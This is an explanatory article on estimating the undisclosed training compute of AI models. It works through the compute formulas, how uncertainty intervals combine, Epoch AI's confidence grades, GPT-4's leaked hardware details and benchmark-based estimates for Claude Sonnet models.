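# Estimating undisclosed AI training compute and capability with intervals and ensembles

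## The quantities, and the ways to state uncertainty about them

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Training runs a large body of data through the model and gradually adjusts its parameters, the numerical values that determine its output. Most of the operations are multiplications and additions of numbers with a fractional part, so the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. The totals are very large, so writers give them in scientific notation, in which 1e25 is a one followed by 25 zeros.

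FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures its speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which has a top speed of 312 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format. At that speed, one A100 completes about 1.9e20 FLOP in a week.

Which operations belong in the total is partly a matter of definition, so two correct figures for the same model can differ. Developers run many experiments and discard many versions before the final run, and estimators usually leave these out because developers seldom report them. There is more disagreement about the later phases of training. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first phase on general data, because fine-tuning a finished model usually added only about 1% to the compute. The EU's AI Act, in an explanatory recital, also counts fine-tuning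 and the generation of synthetic data. The 1% figure is also out of date. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes developers using significant extra compute to expand existing models through reinforcement learning and synthetic data.

Forecasters follow training compute because it has risen steadily and because models trained with more of it have tended to perform better, a pattern described by "scaling laws". Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that training compute has grown 4.4 times a year since 2010. Regulators find it practical because a developer can estimate it before training starts and knows it before release, when nobody has yet tested the model. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact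 capabilities", and its provider takes on extra duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a lower figure, 1e23 FLOP, as one criterion for whether a model is general-purpose. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", though the best available for now.

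The developers whose compute totals matter most tend not to publish them. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited 62 selected systems and found no compute figure for 19 of the 27 closed ones, whose parameters the public cannot download. All 35 open-weight systems had a figure, so the gaps are not random. More broadly, Epoch AI's *Records*, part of the documentation for its model database, lists training compute for only 1,429 of 3,731 models as of November 2026, and many of those entries are Epoch's own estimates.

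### Two formulas

Nearly every estimate starts from one of two formulas. The first counts the operations that the model's design implies:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and tokens that the model reads twice are counted twice. The factor of six is the number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, when the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The backward pass calculates how the error would change with each parameter and with each layer's inputs. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds four.

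For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, the formula should count only the active parameters. It also leaves out some of the work in the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to one another and needs more compute as texts get longer. This omission is usually small for current language models. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8e25 FLOP with the short formula and 4.06e25 with a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%.

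The second formula ignores the model and counts what the hardware did:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for one chip, in FLOP/s. It depends on the number format and is typically about twice as high for 8-bit numbers as for 16-bit ones. Utilization is the share of that peak that a real run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and because some calculations cannot start until others finish. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, another part of the database documentation, gives 30–50% as typical for large distributed runs. Erben and colleagues give a wider range of 20–60%.

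When a developer discloses enough, an estimator can compare the results of both formulas. Meta reported that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 used 1,720,320 hours of A100 time and was trained on two trillion tokens in a single pass. With utilization at 0.40, the hardware formula gives 7.7e23 FLOP, and six times 70 billion parameters times two trillion tokens gives 8.4e23. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, January 2022) made the same comparison for a handful of models and found that the two methods never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. This agreement supports the formulas, but it is weaker evidence that estimates for closed models are accurate, because an estimator has to guess the inputs.

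Epoch prefers to count operations when it can, since utilization is hard to estimate from outside. For closed models, it often estimates compute from hardware instead, because parameter counts and dataset sizes are trade secrets, while public information and compute providers' records contain evidence of chip clusters. When both formulas lack inputs, Epoch sometimes works backwards from test scores, as a later section describes for Claude Sonnet.

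Epoch's standard example of the hardware formula is ImageGPT, an image-generating model that OpenAI announced in 2020. OpenAI wrote that the large version took "roughly 2500 V100-days", meaning 2,500 days of work for one Nvidia V100 chip, however many chips shared it. The product of chips and time is thus already given. The rest goes as follows:

- 2,500 days × 86,400 seconds a day = 2.16e8 chip-seconds
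- 2.16e8 seconds × 125e12 FLOP/s peak speed = 2.7e22 FLOP at full speed
- 2.7e22 FLOP × 0.3 utilization = 8.1e21 FLOP

Only the first line is based on something OpenAI disclosed. OpenAI did not state the number format, and Epoch assumed 16-bit because a large company training a large model in 2020 would probably have used it. The peak of 125e12 applies only if the run used the V100's tensor cores, special circuits that need data in particular shapes. Epoch would normally have assumed 30–40% utilization, but it chose 30% because tensor cores are hard to use fully.

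### Why the errors multiply

Both formulas multiply their inputs, so an error in one input changes the estimate by the same factor. If ImageGPT's true utilization was 0.4, its training compute was a third higher than the estimate. If the chip-days were also a tenth higher than OpenAI's rounded figure, the training compute was 1.47 times the estimate.

Because training compute is the product of chips, time, peak speed and utilization, its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. On a logarithmic scale, an estimate that is three times too high is as far from the truth as one that is three times too low. On the ordinary scale, a factor of three around 8.1e21 runs from 2.7e21 to 2.4e22, which is 5.4e21 below the estimate and 1.6e22 above it. A range that extended 1.6e22 in both directions would include negative compute.

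On a logarithmic scale, the half-widths of independent, normally distributed errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If two inputs are each uncertain by a factor of two at the 90% level, the combined half-width is √(0.30² + 0.30²) ≈ 0.43 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 2.7, compared with the factor of four from multiplying the two worst cases. By the same rule, uncertainties of a factor of 3 and a factor of 1.3 combine to a factor of 3.1. The most uncertain input therefore accounts for most of the interval's width, and refining the others does little to narrow it.

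Independence is a strong assumption. If one leaked document supplies both the number of chips and the length of the run, a leaker with a reason to exaggerate may have inflated both, and the combined uncertainty is then a factor of four again. The calculation also assumes that errors are symmetric, but ImageGPT's 0.3 is at the bottom of Epoch's usual 30–50% range, so on that input alone the true value is more likely to be above the estimate than below it.

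### What an interval claims

A range with a percentage attached can mean two different things. One is a *confidence interval*. If a procedure for computing 95% confidence intervals were repeated on many samples, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Researchers can check this by simulation. *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) describes a check in which researchers generated 1,000 data points, deleted some of the values, filled the gaps and computed an interval. They repeated this 1,000 times for each setting and counted how often the interval contained the true value. A procedure whose 95% intervals contained the true value only 80% of the time would be overconfident.

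A 90% *credible interval* is a range that has a 90% probability of containing the true value, which is how most people read any interval. Calculating one requires a prior, a statement of what the analyst believed before seeing the data. Two analysts with different priors can therefore get different intervals from the same evidence about a training run, even if both do the arithmetic correctly.

For a single undisclosed run, usually only the second reading makes sense. OpenAI trained the large ImageGPT once, so there is no population of repeat trainings to sample from. An estimator's range is a judgment about a fixed but unknown number, even when its author calls it a "confidence interval", as many do. Such judgments can still be checked if the true values become known, because about ninety out of a hundred 90% ranges should contain the true value.

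The source of the uncertainty also matters. Epoch's growth rate of 4.4 times a year is subject to sampling error, because a different selection of models would give a somewhat different slope. Adding models to the database reduces this error. It may also narrow the plausible range for an uncertain input, such as the utilization OpenAI achieved on ImageGPT, but it won't establish the actual value.

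Analysts may also be unsure which assumptions are right, such as whether the run used tensor cores, or whether compute grew along a straight line or the slope changed at some point. An interval computed under one set of assumptions takes them as given, so it can be narrow and wrong. A simulation in *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (2026) illustrates this using data drawn from a distribution with a known mean, with some values missing. Ordinary intervals around the average of the observed values, computed as though nothing were missing, failed to contain the true mean in the large majority of simulation runs. The paper's own intervals account for the missing values and did contain the true mean, but when the spread of the data was also unknown, they did not shrink to zero width however large the sample grew.

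### Monte Carlo simulation, the bootstrap and ensembles

Monte Carlo simulation is the usual tool for uncertain inputs. The analyst describes each input by a range of values and their probabilities, has a computer draw one value for each, runs the formula, and repeats this many thousands of times. The results approximate the distribution of the answer. In the ImageGPT example, if utilization could be anything from 0.3 to 0.5 with equal probability and everything else is fixed, cutting off the lowest and highest 5% of the draws leaves a 90% interval from 8.4e21 to 1.3e22 FLOP. If there is also a one-in-ten chance that the run did not use the fast 16-bit circuits and that peak speed was a quarter of the assumed figure, the interval widens to between 2.7e21 and 1.3e22 FLOP. The draws then form two clumps, with none between 3.4e21 and 8.1e21, in the middle of the interval. Errors in the inputs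 also carry over to the output, and more draws do not correct a bad guess about utilization.

The bootstrap estimates sampling error. Starting from a dataset of 200 models, for example, the analyst draws 200 at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and fits the trend again. After a thousand rounds, the spread of the fitted slopes shows how much the result depends on which models were in the sample. Epoch AI used this method when it broke the growth of training compute into components. It multiplied the component trends together, compared the product with the trend in recorded compute, and found a difference in slope with a 90% interval from −0.4 to 0.7, which includes zero. Resampling cannot detect an error that every record shares. If the utilization assumed for every model were too low, each resample would carry the same bias, and the interval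 would not widen to reflect it. Resampling also helps little where data are scarce, and Epoch had utilization figures for only 22 models in that analysis.

An ensemble is a set of complete alternatives. For an undisclosed training run, each member is a reconstruction, meaning a consistent set of assumptions about chips, time, number format and other inputs that yields a compute figure. The two clumps in the ImageGPT example would make a small ensemble, with one member around 1e22 FLOP and another around 2.7e21. Presenting them separately is more informative than giving the single wide interval. Weighting the members, for example nine to one, turns them back into a probability distribution. An unweighted ensemble shows what is possible but not how likely each member is.

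Many published estimates mix the approaches. In a forecast of how many models will pass a compute threshold, Epoch AI used 80% intervals for uncertain inputs such as the length of training runs, and added "conservative" and "aggressive" scenarios to the main one for assumptions it did not want to combine into a single distribution. Agreement within an ensemble is weaker evidence than it looks, because Costa's warning that observations from a shared source need not have independent errors also applies to estimates. Five reconstructions that all draw on one leak will share its errors.

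### Epoch AI's confidence grades

Epoch gives each model in its database one of three grades rather than a separately calculated interval. Each grade stands for a 90% interval of fixed width on the logarithmic scale. Epoch calls these confidence intervals, but they are closer to credible intervals because its staff assign them by judging the assumptions behind an estimate.

| Grade | Factor either way | Range around an estimate of 1e25 FLOP | Typical basis |
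|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | 3.3e24 to 3e25 | Developer reported the value, or only utilization is a guess |
| Likely | 10 | 1e24 to 1e26 | A more consequential detail, such as number format, is unknown |
| Speculative | about 31 | 3.2e23 to 3.1e26 | Leaks, test scores, or vague statements such as "months" of training |

Epoch gives ImageGPT, a partly disclosed model, the top grade because the usual range for utilization spans a factor of only 1.7, well within a factor of three. MedBERT, a medical language model, was trained for a week on one V100, but there is no record of the number format or whether tensor cores were used. Epoch thinks this alone could change the compute estimate fourfold, so it grades the estimate Likely. GPT-4 is Epoch's example of a Speculative record.

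With bands this wide, a Speculative estimate exactly at the EU's threshold of 1e25 FLOP means the model's actual compute could be anywhere from a thirtieth of the threshold to thirty times it. According to the news site PPC Land, the Commission's guidelines require providers' own estimates to be accurate within 30%, using either a hardware-based or an architecture-based calculation. A company with its own logs can be that accurate, but an outsider usually cannot.

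A grade also covers more than compute. It describes the *most uncertain* of training compute, parameter count and dataset size, ignoring any that Epoch has left blank, so it can make compute look more uncertain than it is. If a developer published its chips, training time, number format and utilization but nothing about the model, compute would be known to well within a factor of three. The first formula would then give the product of parameters and tokens equally well, but not each number separately. If Epoch entered a parameter count that might be off by a factor of ten, it would grade the whole record Likely. A grade should never understate the uncertainty about compute, and it probably does not overstate it often, because Epoch notes that compute is "typically the most uncertain" of the three.

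The definitions appear stable. Epoch AI's *Changelog* dates the 90% wording to June 2024, and its later entries, which run to July 2025, list no changes to the grades. The May 2026 documentation gave the factors as 3, 10 and 31, while the database's main page gave them as 3, 10 and 30 in July 2026. The difference is due to rounding (one and a half orders of magnitude is 31.6). The November 2026 documentation still includes the rule about the most uncertain value.

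It is harder to establish whether nine in ten graded records really fall within their bands. One way is to take models with known figures, hide part of the record, and see how close an estimator gets. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) did this for a related quantity, the carbon emissions from training open models. With some of the details hidden, the median relative error was about 0.57, and the paper concludes that such estimates are accurate to within an order of magnitude. This kind of test can only use models whose developers disclosed the figures, and a method that works on them may do worse on a company that keeps its training runs secret.

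## GPT-4's training compute, reconstructed from leaked details

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, first trained to predict the next token and then fine-tuned using human feedback. The report contains none of the inputs that the two compute formulas need. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

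### The leak

In June 2023, before more details leaked, George Hotz, founder of the self-driving startup Comma.ai, claimed that GPT-4 was a mixture-of-experts model with eight parts of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) reported the rumour and found no statement from OpenAI. It also quoted Soumith Chintala, a founder of the software library PyTorch, who said he "might have heard the same" and guessed that people were sharing such information without wanting to say it aloud.

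On 10 July, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis published a much fuller account, *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023). Patel and Wong wrote that they had gathered their information "from many sources", but named none in the introduction. They argued that OpenAI kept the design closed because others could replicate it, not for safety reasons. The technical details were for paying subscribers, but by the next day copies were circulating on Twitter and Pastebin. Most people who cite the leak therefore rely on a copy of the article, whose own sources are unnamed.

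| Quantity | Leaked value |
|---|---|
| Chips | About 25,000 Nvidia A100s |
| Length of the run | 90 to 100 days |
| Utilization | 32% to 36% |
| Total parameters | About 1.8 trillion |
| Experts | 16 of about 111 billion parameters, two used for each token |
| Shared parameters | About 55 billion |
| Training tokens | About 13 trillion, counting repeats |
| Training compute | About 2.15e25 FLOP |

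The leaked details contain small discrepancies of the kind that rounding and retelling produce. The leaked text put the cost of the run at $63 million, at about $1 per A100-hour. That implies about 63 million chip-hours, but 25,000 chips running for 90 to 100 days amount to 54 to 60 million. LifeArchitect's *GPT-4* page summarises the same leak as 15 experts of 120 billion parameters each, which also makes 1.8 trillion.

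### The hardware route

Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute from its hardware and training time. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch's director, calls such reconstructions "detective work" in AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024): the estimator works out which cluster a developer used, which chips it contained and how long the run took. With the leaked values, the middle of the range for time, and utilization rounded to 0.35, the calculation is:

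- 25,000 chips × 95 days × 86,400 seconds a day = 2.05e11 chip-seconds
- 2.05e11 chip-seconds × 312e12 FLOP/s peak speed = 6.4e25 FLOP at full speed
- 6.4e25 FLOP × 0.35 utilization = 2.24e25 FLOP

Epoch's published figure is 2.1e25, which the same chips and days would give at a utilization of 33%.

Utilization of about a third is low for A100s. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports 48% for BLOOM, an open 176-billion-parameter language model. At 48%, GPT-4's training run would have come to 3.1e25 FLOP. According to the leaked text, utilization was low because hardware failed often, and each failure forced OpenAI to restart from a saved copy of the model. This is believable, because BLOOM's 384 chips had one or two failures a week, and at the same rate per chip a cluster of 25,000 would have nine to nineteen a day.

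### The architecture route

The other formula counts only a mixture-of-experts model's active parameters. If the leak is right, two experts of 111 billion and the 55 billion shared parameters make 277 billion, which the leaked text rounds to 280 billion. The formula then gives

6 × 280e9 parameters × 13e12 tokens = 2.18e25 FLOP,

within 3% of the result from the hardware. The leaked parts also add up to the leaked whole, since sixteen experts of 111 billion plus 55 billion is 1.83 trillion. An estimator who used all 1.8 trillion parameters by mistake would get 1.4e26, more than six times too much.

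The compute estimate depends on the model's internal design as well as its total size. Hotz's version has almost the same number of parameters, but if each token passed through two of its eight experts, at least 440 billion parameters would be active and training would have taken at least 3.4e25 FLOP. The estimate also depends on which training phases the estimator counts. The leaked text describes a later phase in which OpenAI fine-tuned the model on another two trillion tokens to handle images. If those tokens passed through the same 280 billion parameters, that phase added about 3.4e24 FLOP, or 16%.

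### Two routes from one source

The agreement within 3% is weaker confirmation than it looks, because every input to both estimates came from the same leak. The figures for chips, days, parameters and tokens could all be wrong together if a source misled Patel and Wong or somebody invented the details. The agreement does show that the leaked numbers are consistent with one another, which is evidence against a careless fabrication but little evidence against a careful one, because anybody who knows the two formulas can choose numbers that satisfy both.

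The utilization figure weakens the agreement further. At full speed, 25,000 A100s would perform 6.07e25 FLOP in 90 days and 6.74e25 in 100 days. The architecture estimate of 2.18e25 is 36% of the first total and 32% of the second, which matches the leaked utilization range exactly. It seems more likely that somebody calculated this range by dividing the compute by the cluster's capacity than that somebody measured it, although the values are ordinary for a large run. In that case, the hardware estimate reproduces the architecture estimate by construction and doesn't independently confirm it.

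A later article from the same firm supports this conclusion. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, repeat the 2.15e25 FLOP and the 90 to 100 days but give about 20,000 A100s. With a fifth fewer chips, utilization has to rise to between 40% and 44% to reach the same total. If the firm had derived the total from the hardware, the new chip count should have lowered it to about 1.7e25. The total didn't change, so the firm probably derived it another way, most plausibly from the parameters and tokens.

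### Combining the errors

Suppose that the leak is an honest account and only imprecise. As an illustration, let the number of chips be uncertain by a factor of 1.2 either way at the 90% level, the number of days by 1.05 and utilization by 1.3. The chip factor is a little tighter than the revision from 25,000 to 20,000, and the day factor matches the leaked range of 90 to 100. In base-10 logarithms the three half-widths are 0.079, 0.021 and 0.114, and for independent errors they combine as

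√(0.079² + 0.021² + 0.114²) ≈ 0.140.

The 90% interval runs from 1.6e25 to 3.1e25 FLOP, a factor of roughly 1.4 in either direction (10^0.140 ≈ 1.38). Utilization contributes two thirds of the variance and the number of days only 2%.

The errors in chip count and utilization are probably not independent. If they were perfectly correlated, because the source exaggerated both, the combined factor would be 1.6. If instead the source knew the total and somebody worked out utilization from it, too high a chip count would produce too low a utilization, and the errors would cancel. Perfect negative correlation would leave a net uncertainty of 0.035 from those two inputs, and the interval would shrink to a factor of 1.1 after adding the uncertainty in days. The errors cancel in this way when the chip count changes from 25,000 to 20,000 but the total stays the same.

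Cottier and colleagues were estimating the cost of training, which depends on more inputs than compute does, so they combined errors by Monte Carlo simulation. They gave most inputs log-normal distributions, which are bell curves on a logarithmic scale, and gave utilization a normal distribution. They judged chip-hours, the product of chips and time, to be accurate within a factor of three across their dataset. Applying that factor to GPT-4, instead of relying on the leak's apparent precision, gives an overall factor of 3.1 after including the error in utilization, or 7.2e24 to 6.9e25 FLOP. The narrower interval therefore depends on the leaked numbers of chips and days being as accurate as their stated precision suggests.

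### Later figures

Several people have since given figures close to the leaked ones. Some repeat the leak, others may, and it is hard to find one that is certainly independent of it.

*A Really Big Computer* (geohot, 2023), which Hotz posted in August 2023, estimated GPT-4's training compute at 3e25 FLOP, based on 25,000 A100s running for about 90 days. This total is 40% higher than SemiAnalysis's, with the same number of chips and nearly the same training time, so it implies a utilization of about 49%. The post came a month after the leak, so the matching chip count is unsurprising.

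Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a March 2024 speech that the largest current model had 1.8 trillion parameters, according to AnandTech's *The NVIDIA GTC 2024 Keynote Live Blog* (2024). ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* reports his compute figure as "30 billion quadrillion" operations, which is 3e25. Nvidia made the chips, so Huang may well have had private knowledge, but the accounts do not report him naming OpenAI, and the 1.8 trillion figure had already been public for eight months. His 3e25 is also a round number, given in a talk about the need for bigger machines. If it refers to GPT-4, it falls just inside the upper end of the 1.4x interval.

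Inflection said that it trained Inflection-2.5 with "40% of the compute of GPT-4". Epoch AI notes that this would be 8.4e24 FLOP on its own GPT-4 estimate, less than the 1e25 that Inflection reported for the weaker Inflection-2. Epoch therefore assumes that Inflection-2.5 used at least 1e25. Combined with the 40% figure, this would put GPT-4 at 2.5e25 or more, again within the narrow interval. But a company can train a better model with less compute. Inflection also has no obvious access to OpenAI's logs, so it may have compared its own compute with the same leaked total.

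Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy. This estimate appears to be based on the leaked count of 25,000 A100s, so it cannot confirm that count. An A100 at $15,000 comes to about $31,000 with their mark-ups for servers and networking, and 25,000 of them cost about $770 million.

Writers still use the leaked values without establishing whether they are right. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, written after GPT-5's release in 2025, attributes its figures of 25,000 chips and 90 to 100 days to leaked data. Epoch AI's Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, measures new data centres in GPT-4-sized runs and gives 90 to 100 days, without qualification, as the time "it took".

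### Allowing for a false leak

The factor of 1.4 covers only the uncertainty in GPT-4's compute if the leak is broadly true. Estimating the overall uncertainty also requires a distribution for the compute if the leak is false, and a probability for each case. The overall estimate is then a mixture of the two distributions, weighted by those probabilities.

The simulation draws 80% of its values from the leak-based distribution, whose 90% interval extends a factor of 1.4 either way, and 20% from a much vaguer distribution with the same centre, whose 90% interval extends a factor of ten either way. The 90% interval has to be calculated from the combined draws, not by averaging the two widths, and it must exclude 10% of the probability. Leak-based draws almost never land more than a factor of two from the centre, so nearly all of the excluded 10% must come from the vaguer distribution. That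 is half of the vaguer distribution's 20%, so the interval has to cover the other half. The middle half of that bell curve extends a factor of 2.6 either way, which gives a 90% interval of 8.7e24 to 5.8e25 FLOP for the mixture.

| Probability that the leak is right | Factor either way (90%) | Range, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4 | 1.6e25 to 3.1e25 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 1.5e25 to 3.5e25 |
| 80% | 2.6 | 8.7e24 to 5.8e25 |
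| 50% | 6.0 | 3.7e24 to 1.3e26 |
| 0% | 10 | 2.2e24 to 2.2e26 |

Doubt of up to about 10% barely affects the 90% interval, because the interval can leave out almost all of the vague distribution. Beyond that, the interval widens quickly. In the 90% mixture, the doubt is still present in the tails. In the 80% mixture, half of the probability lies within a factor of 1.2 of the centre, but the 99% interval extends a factor of 16 either way. A single bell curve with the same 90% interval would put the 99% limits at a factor of only 4.4. Publishing "2.2e25, within 2.6x" therefore hides both how likely the central figure is and how wrong it could be.

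Using the same centre for both distributions is convenient but hard to defend. If the leak is false, its total gives no reason to centre the vague distribution near 2.2e25. A source who wanted to impress people would have exaggerated, in which case the centre should be lower. Moving it to a third of the leaked total, with the weights and widths unchanged, gives a 90% interval of 2.9e24 to 3.3e25. The leaked figure is nearly eight times the lower bound, while the upper bound is only 1.5 times the leaked figure.

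The 80% is also a judgment. The leak is supported by its internal consistency, by Chintala's remark that he might have heard something similar, and by the fact that the firm was willing to stand by the total a year later. The anonymous sources and the unexplained loss of 5,000 chips count against it. Someone who puts the probability at 90% and someone who puts it at 70% don't disagree much about GPT-4, but their intervals would be factors of 1.5 and 3.9, respectively.

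### Is a factor of 31 too cautious?

Epoch AI's documentation gives GPT-4 as an example of its Speculative grade, because the estimate depends on "secondhand reporting" of the hardware and duration. Dividing and multiplying the estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP by that grade's factor of 31 gives a range from 6.8e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP. This range is much wider than that of any mixture in the table, including the one that gives the leak no weight.

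Evidence from outside the leak rules out much of this range. OpenAI's budget sets the clearest limit on the upper end. *Report on Frontier Model Training* quotes a separate leak of OpenAI's finances, in which the company projected spending $416 million on computing and data in 2022. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August of that year. At $1 per A100-hour and 35% utilization, $416 million would have bought 1.6e26 FLOP, about seven times the central estimate, with nothing left for experiments or for running other models. The top of Epoch's range would have cost about $1.7 billion and used about 190,000 A100s for a full year. Microsoft, OpenAI's investor and cloud provider, may have charged less than $1, but even at half that price, the top of the range would have cost about twice the annual budget.

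The lower end, 6.8e23 FLOP, is also improbable. It is barely twice the 3.14e23 FLOP that *GPT-4 Predictions*, using Epoch's data, gives for GPT-3, OpenAI's previous large model. It is also less than Meta used for Llama 2 70B. Patel and Nishball mention Meta's Llama 3 405B and Nvidia's Nemotron 340B as later models of roughly GPT-4's level, and Epoch estimates 3.8e25 and 1.8e25 FLOP for them from parameters and tokens. Training methods had improved by then, so GPT-4 might have needed more compute to reach the same level. It might have needed less if it was a mixture-of-experts model, but that detail comes from the leak, and a thirtyfold reduction in 2022 would be very surprising even so.

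A factor of 31 is therefore too wide for GPT-4's compute, and the width matters near a legal threshold. Read as a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the Speculative grade leaves a 36% chance that GPT-4 used less than 1e25 FLOP, compared with about 6% under the 80% mixture. Epoch includes GPT-4 in its list of models estimated at 1e25 or above. As of mid-2025, that list labeled GPT-4 "Low-precision", which ranks between "High-precision" and "Speculative", so Epoch's pages differ on how uncertain the number is. Epoch's list gives no width for this label, but another model with the same label, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, has a stated range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26. That is about a factor of three either way, close to the mixture's 2.6.

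The wide grade is still defensible as a rule for the whole database. Epoch's staff cannot build a mixture for each of several thousand models, and a leak about a less famous model may have no budget figures or comparable models to check it against. A single grade for secondhand reports has to be wide enough to cover the reports that turn out to be wrong. For GPT-4, it also has to cover the parameter count, which outsiders know less well than the compute. The spending and the comparable models limit how much compute OpenAI could have used, but they provide almost no evidence about whether the model had eight experts or sixteen.

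## Claude Sonnet's training compute, inferred from test scores and remarks about cost

No leak about Anthropic's Claude models has been as detailed as the one about GPT-4. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* reports that Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 without disclosing its parameter count, architecture, training data or training method. Neither compute formula works without such inputs, so Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of several Claude models from test scores, brief remarks about cost, and comparisons with other models. Sonnet is the mid-sized model in each Claude generation, and Opus is the largest.

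| Model | Epoch's estimate, FLOP | Epoch's label | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6e25 | Low-precision | Test scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4e25 | Low-precision | A remark about cost |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0e25 | Speculative | Comparison with other models |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5e26 | Speculative | Comparison with other models |

### From a score to a compute figure

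The method depends on test scores rising fairly regularly with compute. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) examined 11 model architectures at 36 sizes, across five orders of magnitude of compute. Overall performance followed an S-shaped curve on two large collections of test questions, BIG-Bench and MMLU. Small models score about as well as random guessing, scores rise steadily as models get larger, and the curve flattens near the maximum score.

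Epoch uses this curve in reverse:

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks, or standard tests, for models with known compute and for the models in question. The benchmarks include MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of very hard science questions.
2. For each benchmark, fit a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve) to the scores of the models with known compute.
3. Find the point on each curve that matches the undisclosed model's score, and read off the compute.
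4. Take the median of these figures across all the benchmarks.
5. Test the method by hiding models with known compute and estimating them from the rest.
6. Combine the result with anything else known about the developer's resources.

In its simplest form, the sigmoid is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m))),

where x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which models score 50%, and k sets the steepness. Solving for x gives

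x = m + ln(score / (1 − score)) / k.

Suppose models trained with 1e25 FLOP score 50% on some benchmark, so m = 25, and suppose k = 2. A model that scores 75% then has x = 25 + 1.10/2 = 25.55, or about 3.5e25 FLOP.

Taking the median limits the effect of one odd benchmark, such as a test whose questions leaked into the training data. It doesn't help if the same cause raises a model's scores on every benchmark above what its compute would predict.

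Epoch published the results of its test on hidden models. For the last three rows it hid the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Hidden model | Actual FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6x too high |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1x too high |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9x too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 1.5x too low |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2e23 | 3.5e23 | 2.1x too low |
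| Llama 3 70B | 6.3e24 | 2.0e25 | 3.2x too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8e25 | 4.6e25 | 1.2x too high |

Epoch gives the average error as a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. That interval seems to describe the spread of individual errors, since an interval for the average would be narrower. If so, about one estimate in twenty is off by more than a factor of five. Five of the seven estimates in the table are too high, and the geometric mean of the errors is a factor of 1.4 too high. The table covers only six distinct models, so this could be chance, but there are good reasons to expect an upward bias.

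### Scores near the ceiling

A small error in a test score shifts the compute estimate more where the sigmoid is flat than where it is steep. The sigmoid's local slope is k × score × (1 − score). With k at 2, the slope at a score of 50% is 50 points per order of magnitude, so a 3-point error shifts the estimate by 0.06 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.15. At 95%, the slope is only 9.5 points per order of magnitude, and the same error shifts the estimate by 0.32 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 2.1.

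The factor of 2.1 treats the curve as straight near 95%, but it bends, so errors in the two directions have different effects:

| Score | Factor by the local slope | If the score is 3 points too high | If the score is 3 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.15 | 1.15x too high | 1.15x too low |
| 80% | 1.24 | 1.26x too high | 1.23x too low |
| 90% | 1.47 | 1.57x too high | 1.41x too low |
| 95% | 2.07 | 2.98x too high | 1.78x too low |

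If a model with a true accuracy of 95% scores 98% by chance, the compute estimate triples. At a score of 100%, the formula gives no finite estimate, and the benchmark can only set a lower limit on compute.

Real benchmarks can be much less informative about compute than this example, even in the middle of their range. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, rise by about 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, a 3-point error in the score changes the compute estimate by a factor of 1.8. Most models trained with less than 1e24 FLOP barely beat random guessing, so their scores are almost useless for estimating compute.

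*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) addresses a related problem, estimating a model's parameter count from the obscure facts it knows, and found that scores rise little with size on both the easiest and the hardest questions. Its 1,400 questions fall into seven tiers of difficulty. A tenfold increase in parameters adds 7 points in the easiest tier, 30 in the fourth and 2 in the hardest. An error of 3 points therefore changes the estimated size by a factor of 2.6 in the easiest tier, 1.3 in the fourth and 23 in the hardest. The most useful tests for estimation are those of intermediate difficulty for the model, and these change with every generation of models.

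### Better methods look like more compute

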